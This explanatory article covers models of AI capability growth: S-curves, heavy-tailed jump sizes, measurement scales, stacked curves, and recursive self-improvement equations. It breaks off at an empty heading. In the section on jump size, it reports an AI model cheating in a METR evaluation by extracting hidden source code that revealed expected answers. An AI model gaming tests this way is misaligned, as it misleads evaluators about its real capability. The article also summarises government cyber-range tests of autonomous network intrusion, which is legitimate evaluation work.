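# Sigmoid and heavy-tailed models of AI capability growth, and the size of capability jumps

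## What is a capability jump, and how does its size depend on the scale used?

AI capability growth is the improvement over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Researchers track it with many measures, including the share of test questions a system answers correctly, the length of the tasks it completes, its chess rating, and the computing power used to make it. Several of these have risen at a fairly regular pace for years. A *capability jump* is a gain much larger than the recent trend would produce in the same time. If a measure has doubled every year and then rises sixteenfold in one year, the gain in that year equals four years of progress at the earlier rate.

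Two claims about AI capability growth are common. The first is that every growth curve flattens at some ceiling, a level that growth cannot pass under stated conditions, such as fixed hardware. The second is that a few rare advances account for most of the gain. These claims are compatible, though people sometimes assume that believing in ceilings means disbelieving in enormous jumps. The first describes how capability changes over time, while the second describes a distribution, which assigns a probability to each size a jump could have. Growth can follow an ordinary flattening curve even when nobody knows, to within a factor of a million, how high the ceiling is.

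"A 10% chance of a gain above a millionfold" describes how unsure someone is about one future event. It isn't a frequency. Insurers can estimate how often floods happen by counting past ones, but AI has never taken over AI research, so there are no past cases to count.

### The intelligence explosion

Most of this uncertainty concerns the *intelligence explosion*, a period of much faster AI progress that AI systems bring about by improving AI. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined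 to guess what principles they would use. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage with a proviso that retellings often drop: the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

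Good's argument gives a reason to think that one improvement leads to another, but leaves open whether each is bigger or smaller than the one before. Even an endless series of improvements can produce a small total gain. For example, gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never take a system more than about 21% above its starting point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, makes the chain explicit, with one AI building a second, the second a third, and so on. Ord uses the usual name for this, recursive self-improvement, broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die out.

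In such a loop, *generation time* is the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build. *Software progress* is all AI improvement from sources other than more computing power, namely algorithms, data, training methods, and the tools around a model. A *software intelligence explosion* is an intelligence explosion driven by software progress alone. *Effective compute* is the computing power behind a model multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that power, so a company with twice the chips and three times the efficiency has six times the effective compute. *Returns to research*, written r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, automated research accelerates.

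### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The rate of growth is proportional to the current level, or dA/dt = kA, where A is the capability measure and k is a constant.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor by which a measure multiplies each period rises. In the series 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024, that factor goes from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. Ord shows that such growth need not reach infinity at a definite date. If monthly growth runs at 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, the measure rises roughly as e to the power 0.05t², with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for curves that have a vertical asymptote.

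The third shape is the *S-curve*, or sigmoid, which starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A nears K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a halt. With a ceiling of 100, one such series runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91, 95. The curve is steepest around 50, at the *inflection point*, and flattens after that. The first four or five terms are hard to tell from plain doubling, so a ceiling is hard to spot from early data.

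If the numbers in the logistic series are percentages of test questions answered correctly, the odds of a right answer start at 1 to 99 and double at every step. The same progress is therefore an S-curve when measured in percentages and an exponential when measured in odds.

### Heavy and thin tails

Human height has a thin tail. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall. If he joined a thousand people with an average height of 1.70 metres, the average would rise by a millimetre. Wealth has a heavy tail. If someone with $100 billion joined a thousand people who each had $100,000, the average would rise from $100,000 to about $100 million, and that one person would own 99.9% of the group's wealth.

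A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and thin-tailed when it falls at least as fast as some exponential. If the chance of exceeding a size halves each time the size goes up by one unit, the chance of exceeding 20 units is about one in a million. If the chance instead halves each time the size doubles, starting from certainty at size 1, the chance of exceeding 20 is one in twenty.

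That second rule is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is x raised to the power −a, where a is called the *tail exponent*. When a is 1, the chance halves each time x doubles. The mean is infinite when a is 1 or less. For example, when a is exactly 1, the chance of a size between 1 and 2 is a half, between 2 and 4 a quarter, and between 4 and 8 an eighth. Each band is half as likely as the one below it but holds values twice as large, so each of the infinitely many bands adds the same amount to the mean. Many heavy-tailed distributions have a finite mean, but even in those, a few cases can make up most of the total.

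### What people mean by the size of a jump

Suppose a capability measure has been rising tenfold, or one *order of magnitude* (OOM), a year. AI then takes over the research, and for six months progress is ten times faster, with a new model every month. Afterwards, progress returns to its old pace. How big was the jump?

The size of a single jump can be described in several ways. Each system beat the last by a factor of about seven, whereas monthly releases at the earlier pace would each have brought a gain of about 20%. Progress ran at a rate of ten years of earlier progress per calendar year. The total gain from beginning to end was 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000, or five years of progress at the earlier pace. Quoting "seven", "ten" or "a hundred thousand" without saying which quantity is meant will confuse people.

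Ord uses size in all of these senses, for different purposes. Ord worries about bigger gains per release because society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. A decade of progress each year could be dangerous even if AI only sped up progress along the existing curve. The final plateau determines what the systems can do after the explosion, and Ord thinks it could be well short of the limits of intelligence.

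The total gain and the pace of progress can also vary independently. A single discovery may suddenly double a model's efficiency without changing the pace of later progress. Ten years of progress per year, sustained for only two weeks, gives a total gain of about 2.4 times. If the ceiling is 2 OOMs above the starting point, the total gain cannot exceed a hundredfold at any pace. *Explosion size* means the total gain, in OOMs or in years of progress at the earlier pace, over a stated period or until the pace returns to its earlier level.

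### Chess progress on two scales

A total gain has no size until somebody chooses a scale. Ord separates two obstacles to measuring that size. The familiar one is that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and so on what to measure. A second, neglected obstacle would remain even if they agreed and all ranked AI systems in the same order. The ranking would show which of two systems is better but not whether the gap between them is large, because any set of numbers that rises along the ranking fits it equally well.

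Chess is a good case because it has a long record. In a January 2018 blog post, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Elo is the standard rating system for chess, and a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. CITP used this to argue against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers bring only linear improvements in design, so there is no explosion.

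Ord argues that chess progress looks linear partly because it is measured in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and 400 points means 10 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year is improving linearly in Elo, but it is equally correct to say that its odds against an opponent who never changes rise by a third every year, or tenfold every eight years.

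This weakens the Princeton argument without refuting it. Good's loop requires better designers to produce still better ones sooner, or to make a bigger improvement each time, and neither Elo nor the odds of winning measures that directly. The post's argument about inputs is stronger. Computing power improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but people did not become ten billion times happier, because each further doubling gave them less of what they wanted. Ord similarly worries that even unlimited effective compute might leave current kinds of AI weak wherever there is no clean way to score the quality of an answer.

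Some facts about a capability jump don't depend on the scale used. If AI reaches in 2027 a level that it would otherwise have reached in 2036, it is nine years ahead of schedule on any scale that ranks the systems the same way. That is a good reason to express explosion size in years of earlier progress. But the estimate of when the old trend would have reached that level does depend on the scale, because a straight line through percentages gives a different date from a straight line through odds. Ord finds that a curve that reaches infinity on a certain date still does so after taking logarithms, even though taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth.

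### When a measure goes to infinity

A change of scale can make a finite improvement look infinite. Ord compares mean time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines, with the percentage of tasks a system gets right. As the percentage approaches 100, the time between failures approaches infinity, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that appears under one way of measuring and disappears under another.

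The table shows five levels of reliability on several scales. The last column gives the lead, in Elo points, of a chess player who wins that share of games.

| Success rate | Odds of success | Average tasks per failure | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 10 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 100 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

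Going from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point, about 400 Elo points, or a tenfold gain, depending on the column.

This matters for AI because one of the most widely used capability measures behaves a little like the time between failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. In a note of January 2026, METR explains that the horizon represents the amount of human labour an AI can replace, and warns against reading it as the time an AI can work unattended. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software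 tasks, so a model's horizon depends on the kind of task.

A simplified model shows how an AI's time horizon can grow without limit. Suppose an AI has a fixed chance of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of human work. If the chance is 10%, its 50% horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 1% the horizon is 69 hours, at 0.1% it is 693 hours, and at zero it is infinite. These figures are only an illustration, because METR fits a different curve to its data, but there too the horizon grows as errors become rarer. METR accepts in its note that there is "a good argument" that fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would not show that an AI is fully general. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's set, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or at original work, and another system might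 do the same tasks with far less computing power.

The size of a jump also depends on the scoring rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that cheats more than its predecessor could show a jump in time horizon under one scoring rule and a much smaller one under another.

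### Pass/fail tests

A pass/fail test can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has 50 stages that must all succeed, and the outcome of each is independent of the others. A system that completes each stage 90% of the time finishes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per stage it finishes 8% of the time, at 99% about 60%, and at 99.9% about 95%. Testers who run a dozen attempts per model would probably record no successes for the first system and eleven or twelve for the last, even if skill at the single stages had improved smoothly.

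On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a possible example of a capability jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. This range had no deliberately planted way in, unlike AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

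The AISI score rose from zero to the maximum between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but it is harder to say how much the underlying skill improved. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared the same two models on single tasks and found modest gains: from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Such gains, multiplied along a chain of steps, could produce much of the AISI result. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

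However, Irregular's main finding from its FrontierCyber test was a sharp increase in capability. AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Most likely, the improvement was real and fairly large, and pass/fail scoring made it look even larger. A record of how far Sol got in its failed runs would be much more informative than the number of passes.

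The same scoring also misses progress at the top of the scale. The success rate stayed at 100% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Thesis9 reports that the median cost of a solution fell from $429 to about $168. Many tests are now at or near their maximum scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Because scores on these tests can't exceed 100%, they have to flatten even if the systems keep improving.

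### Tails also depend on the scale

Whether a distribution of jump sizes has a heavy tail depends on the scale used. If an explosion always has an even chance of gaining one more OOM before it stops, however far it has already gone, then its size in OOMs has a thin tail. The average is about 1.4 OOMs, and the chance of passing 20 is about one in a million.

If the same beliefs are expressed in raw multiples, the chance of exceeding a tenfold gain is 1/2, a hundredfold gain 1/4, and a thousandfold gain 1/8. This pattern is a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.3, so the average multiple is infinite. For the average to be finite, each further order of magnitude would have to cut the chance by more than a factor of ten. If capability is measured as a percentage score, jump sizes can't have a long tail, because no score exceeds 100%. Whether a decision should be based on the average multiple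 or the average number of orders of magnitude depends on how much more a thousandfold gain matters than a tenfold one.

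## Why do technologies follow S-curves, and what happens when the curves are stacked?

The logistic curve is exponential growth with a brake. To put a limit on exponential growth, dA/dt = kA, multiply the right-hand side by something that is 1 when A is tiny and 0 when A reaches the ceiling K. The simplest choice is a straight line between those two points, 1 − A/K, which gives:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

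A is any quantity that grows over time, k is its growth rate while A is far below the ceiling K, and 1 − A/K is the share of the ceiling that remains. With k at 50% a year and a ceiling of 100, A grows at 45% a year when it is at 10, 25% at 50, and 5% at 90. The absolute gain rises from 4.5 units a year at 10 to 12.5 at 50, then falls back to 4.5 at 90, which gives the curve its S shape.

To solve the equation, look at the ratio A/(K − A), the ground covered over the ground left. Its growth rate is dA/dt divided by A(1 − A/K), which is just k, so the ratio grows exponentially with no brake at all. If t₀ is the date when A reaches half the ceiling, then:

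A = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, which takes 4.4/k, or just under nine years in the example.

Not all S-curves use the straight-line brake. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, names the logistic and the Gompertz curve as the two that forecasters use most. The logistic grows fastest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, and is symmetrical about that point. The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at 37% of the ceiling and then takes longer to flatten. So a forecaster who knew that a technology was at its inflection point would expect it to double from there under the logistic and to grow 2.7-fold under the Gompertz.

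### Where the brake comes from

In an epidemic, the equation follows from counting new infections. Suppose A people in a population of K are infected, and each has k contacts a day close enough to pass on the disease. A share A/K of those contacts already have it, so only the remaining 1 − A/K can become new cases. Real epidemics usually end before everyone is infected, because people recover and stop infecting others. If each case would infect two others in a population where no one has had the disease, the outbreak ends with about 80% infected.

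Product adoption follows similar arithmetic. Owners persuade their friends to buy, and over time more of those friends already own one. Here K is the number of people who want the product at its current price, so a price cut can raise it. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023), which fits logistic curves to cumulative patent counts, attributes the S-shape of adoption to network effects, learning and limited resources. It warns that estimates of K can be very uncertain and unstable for a young technology with a short record.

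A method's performance levels off when engineers have made the easy improvements and are approaching some limit in the physics or the design, not because it runs out of people to spread to. For example, a propeller's blade tips move faster than the aircraft and lose efficiency as they pass the speed of sound, so extra engine power adds less and less speed. This mechanism gives no reason for growth to slow by the logistic factor 1 − A/K. The logistic curve may still fit, but here it is an analogy, and nobody can find the ceiling in advance by counting, as they could with a town's inhabitants.

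The number of AI users has to level off, since there are only about eight billion people, but that doesn't limit what the systems can do. People sometimes confuse adoption with performance when they talk about AI.

### The airspeed record

Stacking happens when one method flattens and a new one takes over. Aircraft speed is a popular example. These are some of the official records:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
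|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston and propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston and propeller | 204 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston and propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Turbojet | 1,323 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 3,332 |
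| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet | 3,530 |

The propeller curve flattened. The fastest piston-engined aircraft in level flight reached 855 km/h in 2017, only 13% above the 1939 record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on AI forecasting, describes the whole airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, each of which engineers improved until it hit its limits. The essay mistakenly names ramjets, which have no compressor and rely on forward speed to squeeze the incoming air, as the last generation. The SR-71 flew on turbojets, but the mistake is understandable because above Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound) the air inlet supplied about 54% of the thrust and the engine proper only about 18%.

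Jet speed records don't form a single S-curve either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, part of a project on sudden jumps in the history of technology, finds that records rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to 1955, and by 129 mph a year from 1956 to 1965. The steep rise began about ten years after jets took the record, once designers had learned to build supersonic aircraft. A historian could treat supersonic flight as a new method with its own curve. But if historians can add a curve wherever the data bend upwards, stacked S-curves will fit almost any history, so a good fit is weak evidence for them.

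AI Impacts treats the earlier trend as a straight line and counts the Fairey Delta 2 record as a jump equal to 19 years of progress. At the average growth rate since 1906, about 7% a year, the same jump equals only four or five years of progress.

The record has stood since 1976, partly because of heat. *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* (Invention & Technology) recounts that air friction heated the SR-71 above 600°F (about 320°C), too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed had to learn to work with titanium. *The SR-71 Blackbird Could Hit Mach 3.49 (But There Is a Catch)* (The National Interest) cites a former SR-71 pilot who says the engine temperature must not exceed 427°C. He puts the aircraft's absolute limit at around Mach 3.55, because beyond that the inlet could no longer position the shock wave correctly. The record flight was at Mach 3.3, according to *The Fastest Jet Flight in History*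 (Air & Space).

Those limits applied to one aircraft, but others have flown faster. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. The uncrewed X-43A, powered by an air-breathing ramjet with supersonic combustion, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither took off under its own power, so neither counts towards the record in the table.

Aircraft speeds stopped rising mainly because the US government was no longer willing to pay for faster planes. According to Invention & Technology, the White House cut a planned fleet of 62 Mach 3 bombers to a prototype in 1959, because missiles could do the job. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, then refused to spend money that Congress had approved for a fighter based on the SR-71. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted down the American supersonic airliner by 215 to 204. The historian Richard Hallion, in Smithsonian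 magazine's *Why We Miss the X-15*, likewise blames cancelled programmes and a lack of money for the stall in research on still faster aircraft.

Astral Codex Ten seems optimistic in arguing that a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted where the airspeed record would stop. In 1956 the US Air Force had just ordered the X-15, and a company was testing the engine for a Mach 3.7 fighter. Invention & Technology writes that there was "every reason to expect this pace to continue". A forecaster would have had to foresee both how missiles would affect bomber budgets and how a vote that six people could have reversed would turn out.

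### Multiplying S-curves

When one technology replaces another, as jet engines replaced propellers, the record at any date is the best of the available curves. In other technologies the parts combine, and improvements to one multiply the effect of improvements to another. Effective compute is an example, because it is defined as computing power times software efficiency.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies the idea to AI capability as a whole. It treats a language model's ability as the product of two components, the base model and reasoning. The base model improved as companies scaled up data and model size. Reasoning means training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. Each component follows an S-curve, and the reasoning curve began to rise steeply as the base model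 curve was flattening.

They prove a theorem about a simplified version with any number of components:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

In this formula, x is time, σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and k is now the number of components. The inflection points are α apart, and the theorem requires α to be at least 2.

The proof uses the fact that the logistic curve σ(x − iα) is almost exactly the exponential e^(x − iα) long before its inflection point and almost exactly 1 long after it. Components that have flattened therefore barely change the product, which at any moment grows roughly as e^(mx), where m is the number of components that have not yet flattened. Before time zero, all k components are still rising, and f stays within a factor of five of a constant times e^(kx). After the last inflection point, at x = kα, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can grow at most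 fourfold from there.

Ge and colleagues summarise this as exponential progress until the final inflection point. That is loose, as they partly acknowledge, because the rate falls each time a component flattens. With four widely spaced components, it goes like this:

| Components still rising | Growth per unit of time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55-fold | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20-fold | 0.23 |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 0.35 |
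| 1 | 2.7-fold | 0.69 |
| 0 | none | none |

The doubling time quadruples before growth stops, so someone who tracked it carefully would get a good deal of warning. On a logarithmic chart, where an exponential is a straight line, the total rises in a straight line at first and then levels off. Between the first and last inflection points, the total is close to exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which is one side of a bell curve.

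A small change to the model removes that warning. In the theorem, a component that has barely started multiplies the total by nearly zero. A method that nobody has invented yet would more naturally multiply the total by 1, which leaves it unchanged. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning this way in the version they fit to AI data, where its factor is 1 plus a multiple of an S-curve.

Suppose each new method eventually multiplies performance by ten, and a new one arrives every three years. Performance then rises tenfold every three years, doubling about every 11 months, with slight ripples. Five methods together give a 100,000-fold gain over about fifteen years. Growth continues at the same rate if a sixth method arrives on time, but performance flattens within a few years if it doesn't. The data from the first fifteen years look the same in both cases.

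So the total can follow an exponential trend even if every method follows an S-curve, and knowing that each method will level off isn't enough to predict when the total will. That would require knowing how many methods are still to come, how much each will add, and when they will arrive. If the methods' contributions vary enormously, as they can under a heavy-tailed distribution, a single late method could add more than all the others combined.

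The argument doesn't justify simply extending the line, either, because that assumes new methods will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees this. They say the data cannot settle whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, and they leave the question to people who know the field. Astral Codex Ten stresses the opposite error of expecting the curve to bend just when one happens to be looking. Its examples include energy forecasters who predicted, year after year, that solar installations would level off, while installations kept growing.

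Exponential growth also depends on the S-curves multiplying. If ten equal S-curves add up instead, the total follows a straight line. Ge and colleagues call the multiplicative assumption critical to their theory and say it still needs substantial work to validate.

### What cost records show

If most technologies are stacks of S-curves, their long-run records could look exponential or show plateaus. The best tests use costs, because unit costs can be compared across very different products. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected inflation-adjusted costs and production figures for 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years. It tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and scoring its forecasts for later years.

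One formula was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

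The two laws are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, their predictions are the same. Their predictions differ when production levels off. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of cumulative production takes about twice as long as the one before, so under Wright's law costs fall more and more slowly. An S-curve in adoption would then make costs flatten, even if the technology were far from any physical limit. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of production levelling off to test this.

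Farmer and Lafond tested constant percentage change more closely in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. Their model adds random shocks that accumulate, so its expected range of error widens the further ahead it forecasts. The actual errors matched that range well, with little evidence of heavy tails.

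Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar modules, 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing. Performance also seems to improve at very different rates depending on the technology. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, each roughly constant over time.

This is good evidence that constant percentage change is a sensible default for a decade or so, but much weaker evidence against ceilings, because neither Nagy and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond tested a logistic curve against the exponential trends. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies without clear improvement, which would have excluded any that had flattened early in their records. Some costs show no long-term trend. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, while the price of a watt of solar capacity fell 2,330-fold between 1956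 and 2013.

Many of the series are also too short and noisy to show a gradual slowdown. Solar costs fell by 10% a year on average, but the yearly change typically differed from that average by 15 percentage points. Fifteen years of such data can determine the average only to within about four points. A technology on a logistic curve has slowed by a third when it reaches a third of its ceiling, from 10% a year to 6.7%, and noise this large would hide that difference.

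Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than their method predicted, which hints at flattening, but they caution that few series are long enough to test such horizons. Both papers also cite earlier studies in which computers did the opposite, improving faster than exponentially over long periods, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

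## How does the curve change when AI does the research?

Unlike solar panels, which don't design their successors, AI software already does part of the work of improving AI software. If it comes to do all of that work, each improvement will add to the labour available for the next one.

Models of this loop need an equation for how research turns into progress. Ord traces the usual one to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 in a theory of economic growth. For software it reads:

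dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, and doubling it halves the computing power needed to do the same work. R is the amount of research labour, and a is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. Researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as software improves.

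For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls by 19% each time software doubles, so steady exponential growth requires 52% more researchers per doubling.

When research labour grows exponentially, software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r, and is about 1.7 in this example.

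### When AI supplies the labour

Now let AI systems that match human researchers do all the work, on a fixed stock of chips C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R = C × S. Putting that into the research equation gives:

dS/dt = a × C^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on S has risen by λ, from 0.7 to 1.2 in the example. Each doubling of software now doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by 41%, while harder ideas slow it by 19%. The net effect is a 15% rise in the growth rate per doubling of software, so the growth rate doubles after five doublings.

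This new exponent, m, is the one Ord studies. Its link to r is:

m = 1 + p(1 − 1/r)

Here p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when parallel labour doubles, which is λ in the equation above. If r is above 1, m is too, and growth accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down. The value of p changes how strongly the pace rises or falls but doesn't move the threshold:

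| r | m if p = 1 | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | m if p = 0.5 | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 135% | 0.79 | 116% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 63% | 1.33 | 79% |

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the threshold for accelerating progress with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

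Software can still improve a lot while its growth slows. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

An r of exactly 1 seems like too much of a coincidence to expect. Forethought suggests that people might still keep progress close to r = 1 by adding barriers when AI seems to be moving too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened COVID restrictions.

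### Hyperbolic growth

If m stays above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so the curve goes vertical on a definite date. With m at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 months. The first half of that period brings a 32-fold gain, as do the next quarter and the eighth after that.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 has this effect. With an exponent of 1 + 1/n, the vertical rise comes after n units of time. One unit is the time the total would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 if it kept growing at its starting rate. The rise therefore comes after one unit for an exponent of 2, five for 1.2, and a hundred for 1.01.

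Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. With fixed hardware, software presumably has some limit, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Ord defends hyperbolic models by arguing that a curve which fits for only a short time may still fit over an enormous range of capability, because capability grows so much in that time.

The assumption that R = C × S is more doubtful. It treats labour as the only input to research, but AI research also needs experiments, which have to run on the same fixed chips. Forethought notes that better software makes each experiment use less computing power, so the number of experiments can keep rising. But computing power grew quickly while people made past discoveries, and each new scale of computer may have made further discoveries easy to find. Forethought guesses that r is roughly 0.5 to 2 with hardware fixed,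 so progress could either accelerate or fizzle out.

S also measures efficiency, so the equation models more AI labour, not directly smarter AI. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and considers it a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence. That holds only if the rest of the model does, and a shortage of experiments could make actual growth slower than the equation predicts.

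### People and machines working together

AI won't take over all the research on a single day. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled a gradual handover. People add to knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed. If V is the computers' contribution as a multiple of the people's, and time is in suitable units, the model comes down to:

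dV/dt = V(1 + V)

This is the logistic equation with the minus sign changed to a plus, so the bracket grows without limit instead of shrinking to zero. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, the computers contribute a tenth as much as people about seven years before the curve goes vertical, and as much as people two years before it does.

Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But the curve still rose vertically under the much weaker assumption that computing power grows as the square of knowledge. The vertical rise disappeared when computing power was only proportional to knowledge.

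Hal Finney, a programmer, raised a different objection in an exchange preserved in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). He expected diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more computers and people to stop knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power. The research equation represents these effects with β and λ, and still allows hyperbolic growth when both are mild enough.

The online essay *Modelling Continuous Progress* examines how handing research over to AI affects the amount of warning. It starts with an equation from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which AI's contribution to its own improvement begins all at once. The essay replaces this sudden start with a logistic curve, so that AI can use a growing share of its ability for research as it improves. Growth then departs from the old trend earlier and more gradually.

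In one run, scaled to a world economy that doubles about every 23 years, the economy in the gradual version doubled in 9 years, then in 4, then in about one. In the version with the switch, it doubled twice in 23 years each, then in one year. The settings were close to arbitrary, so the run is not a forecast, but it shows that two paths can lead to the same very fast growth with very different amounts of warning.

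### Acceleration without a vertical rise

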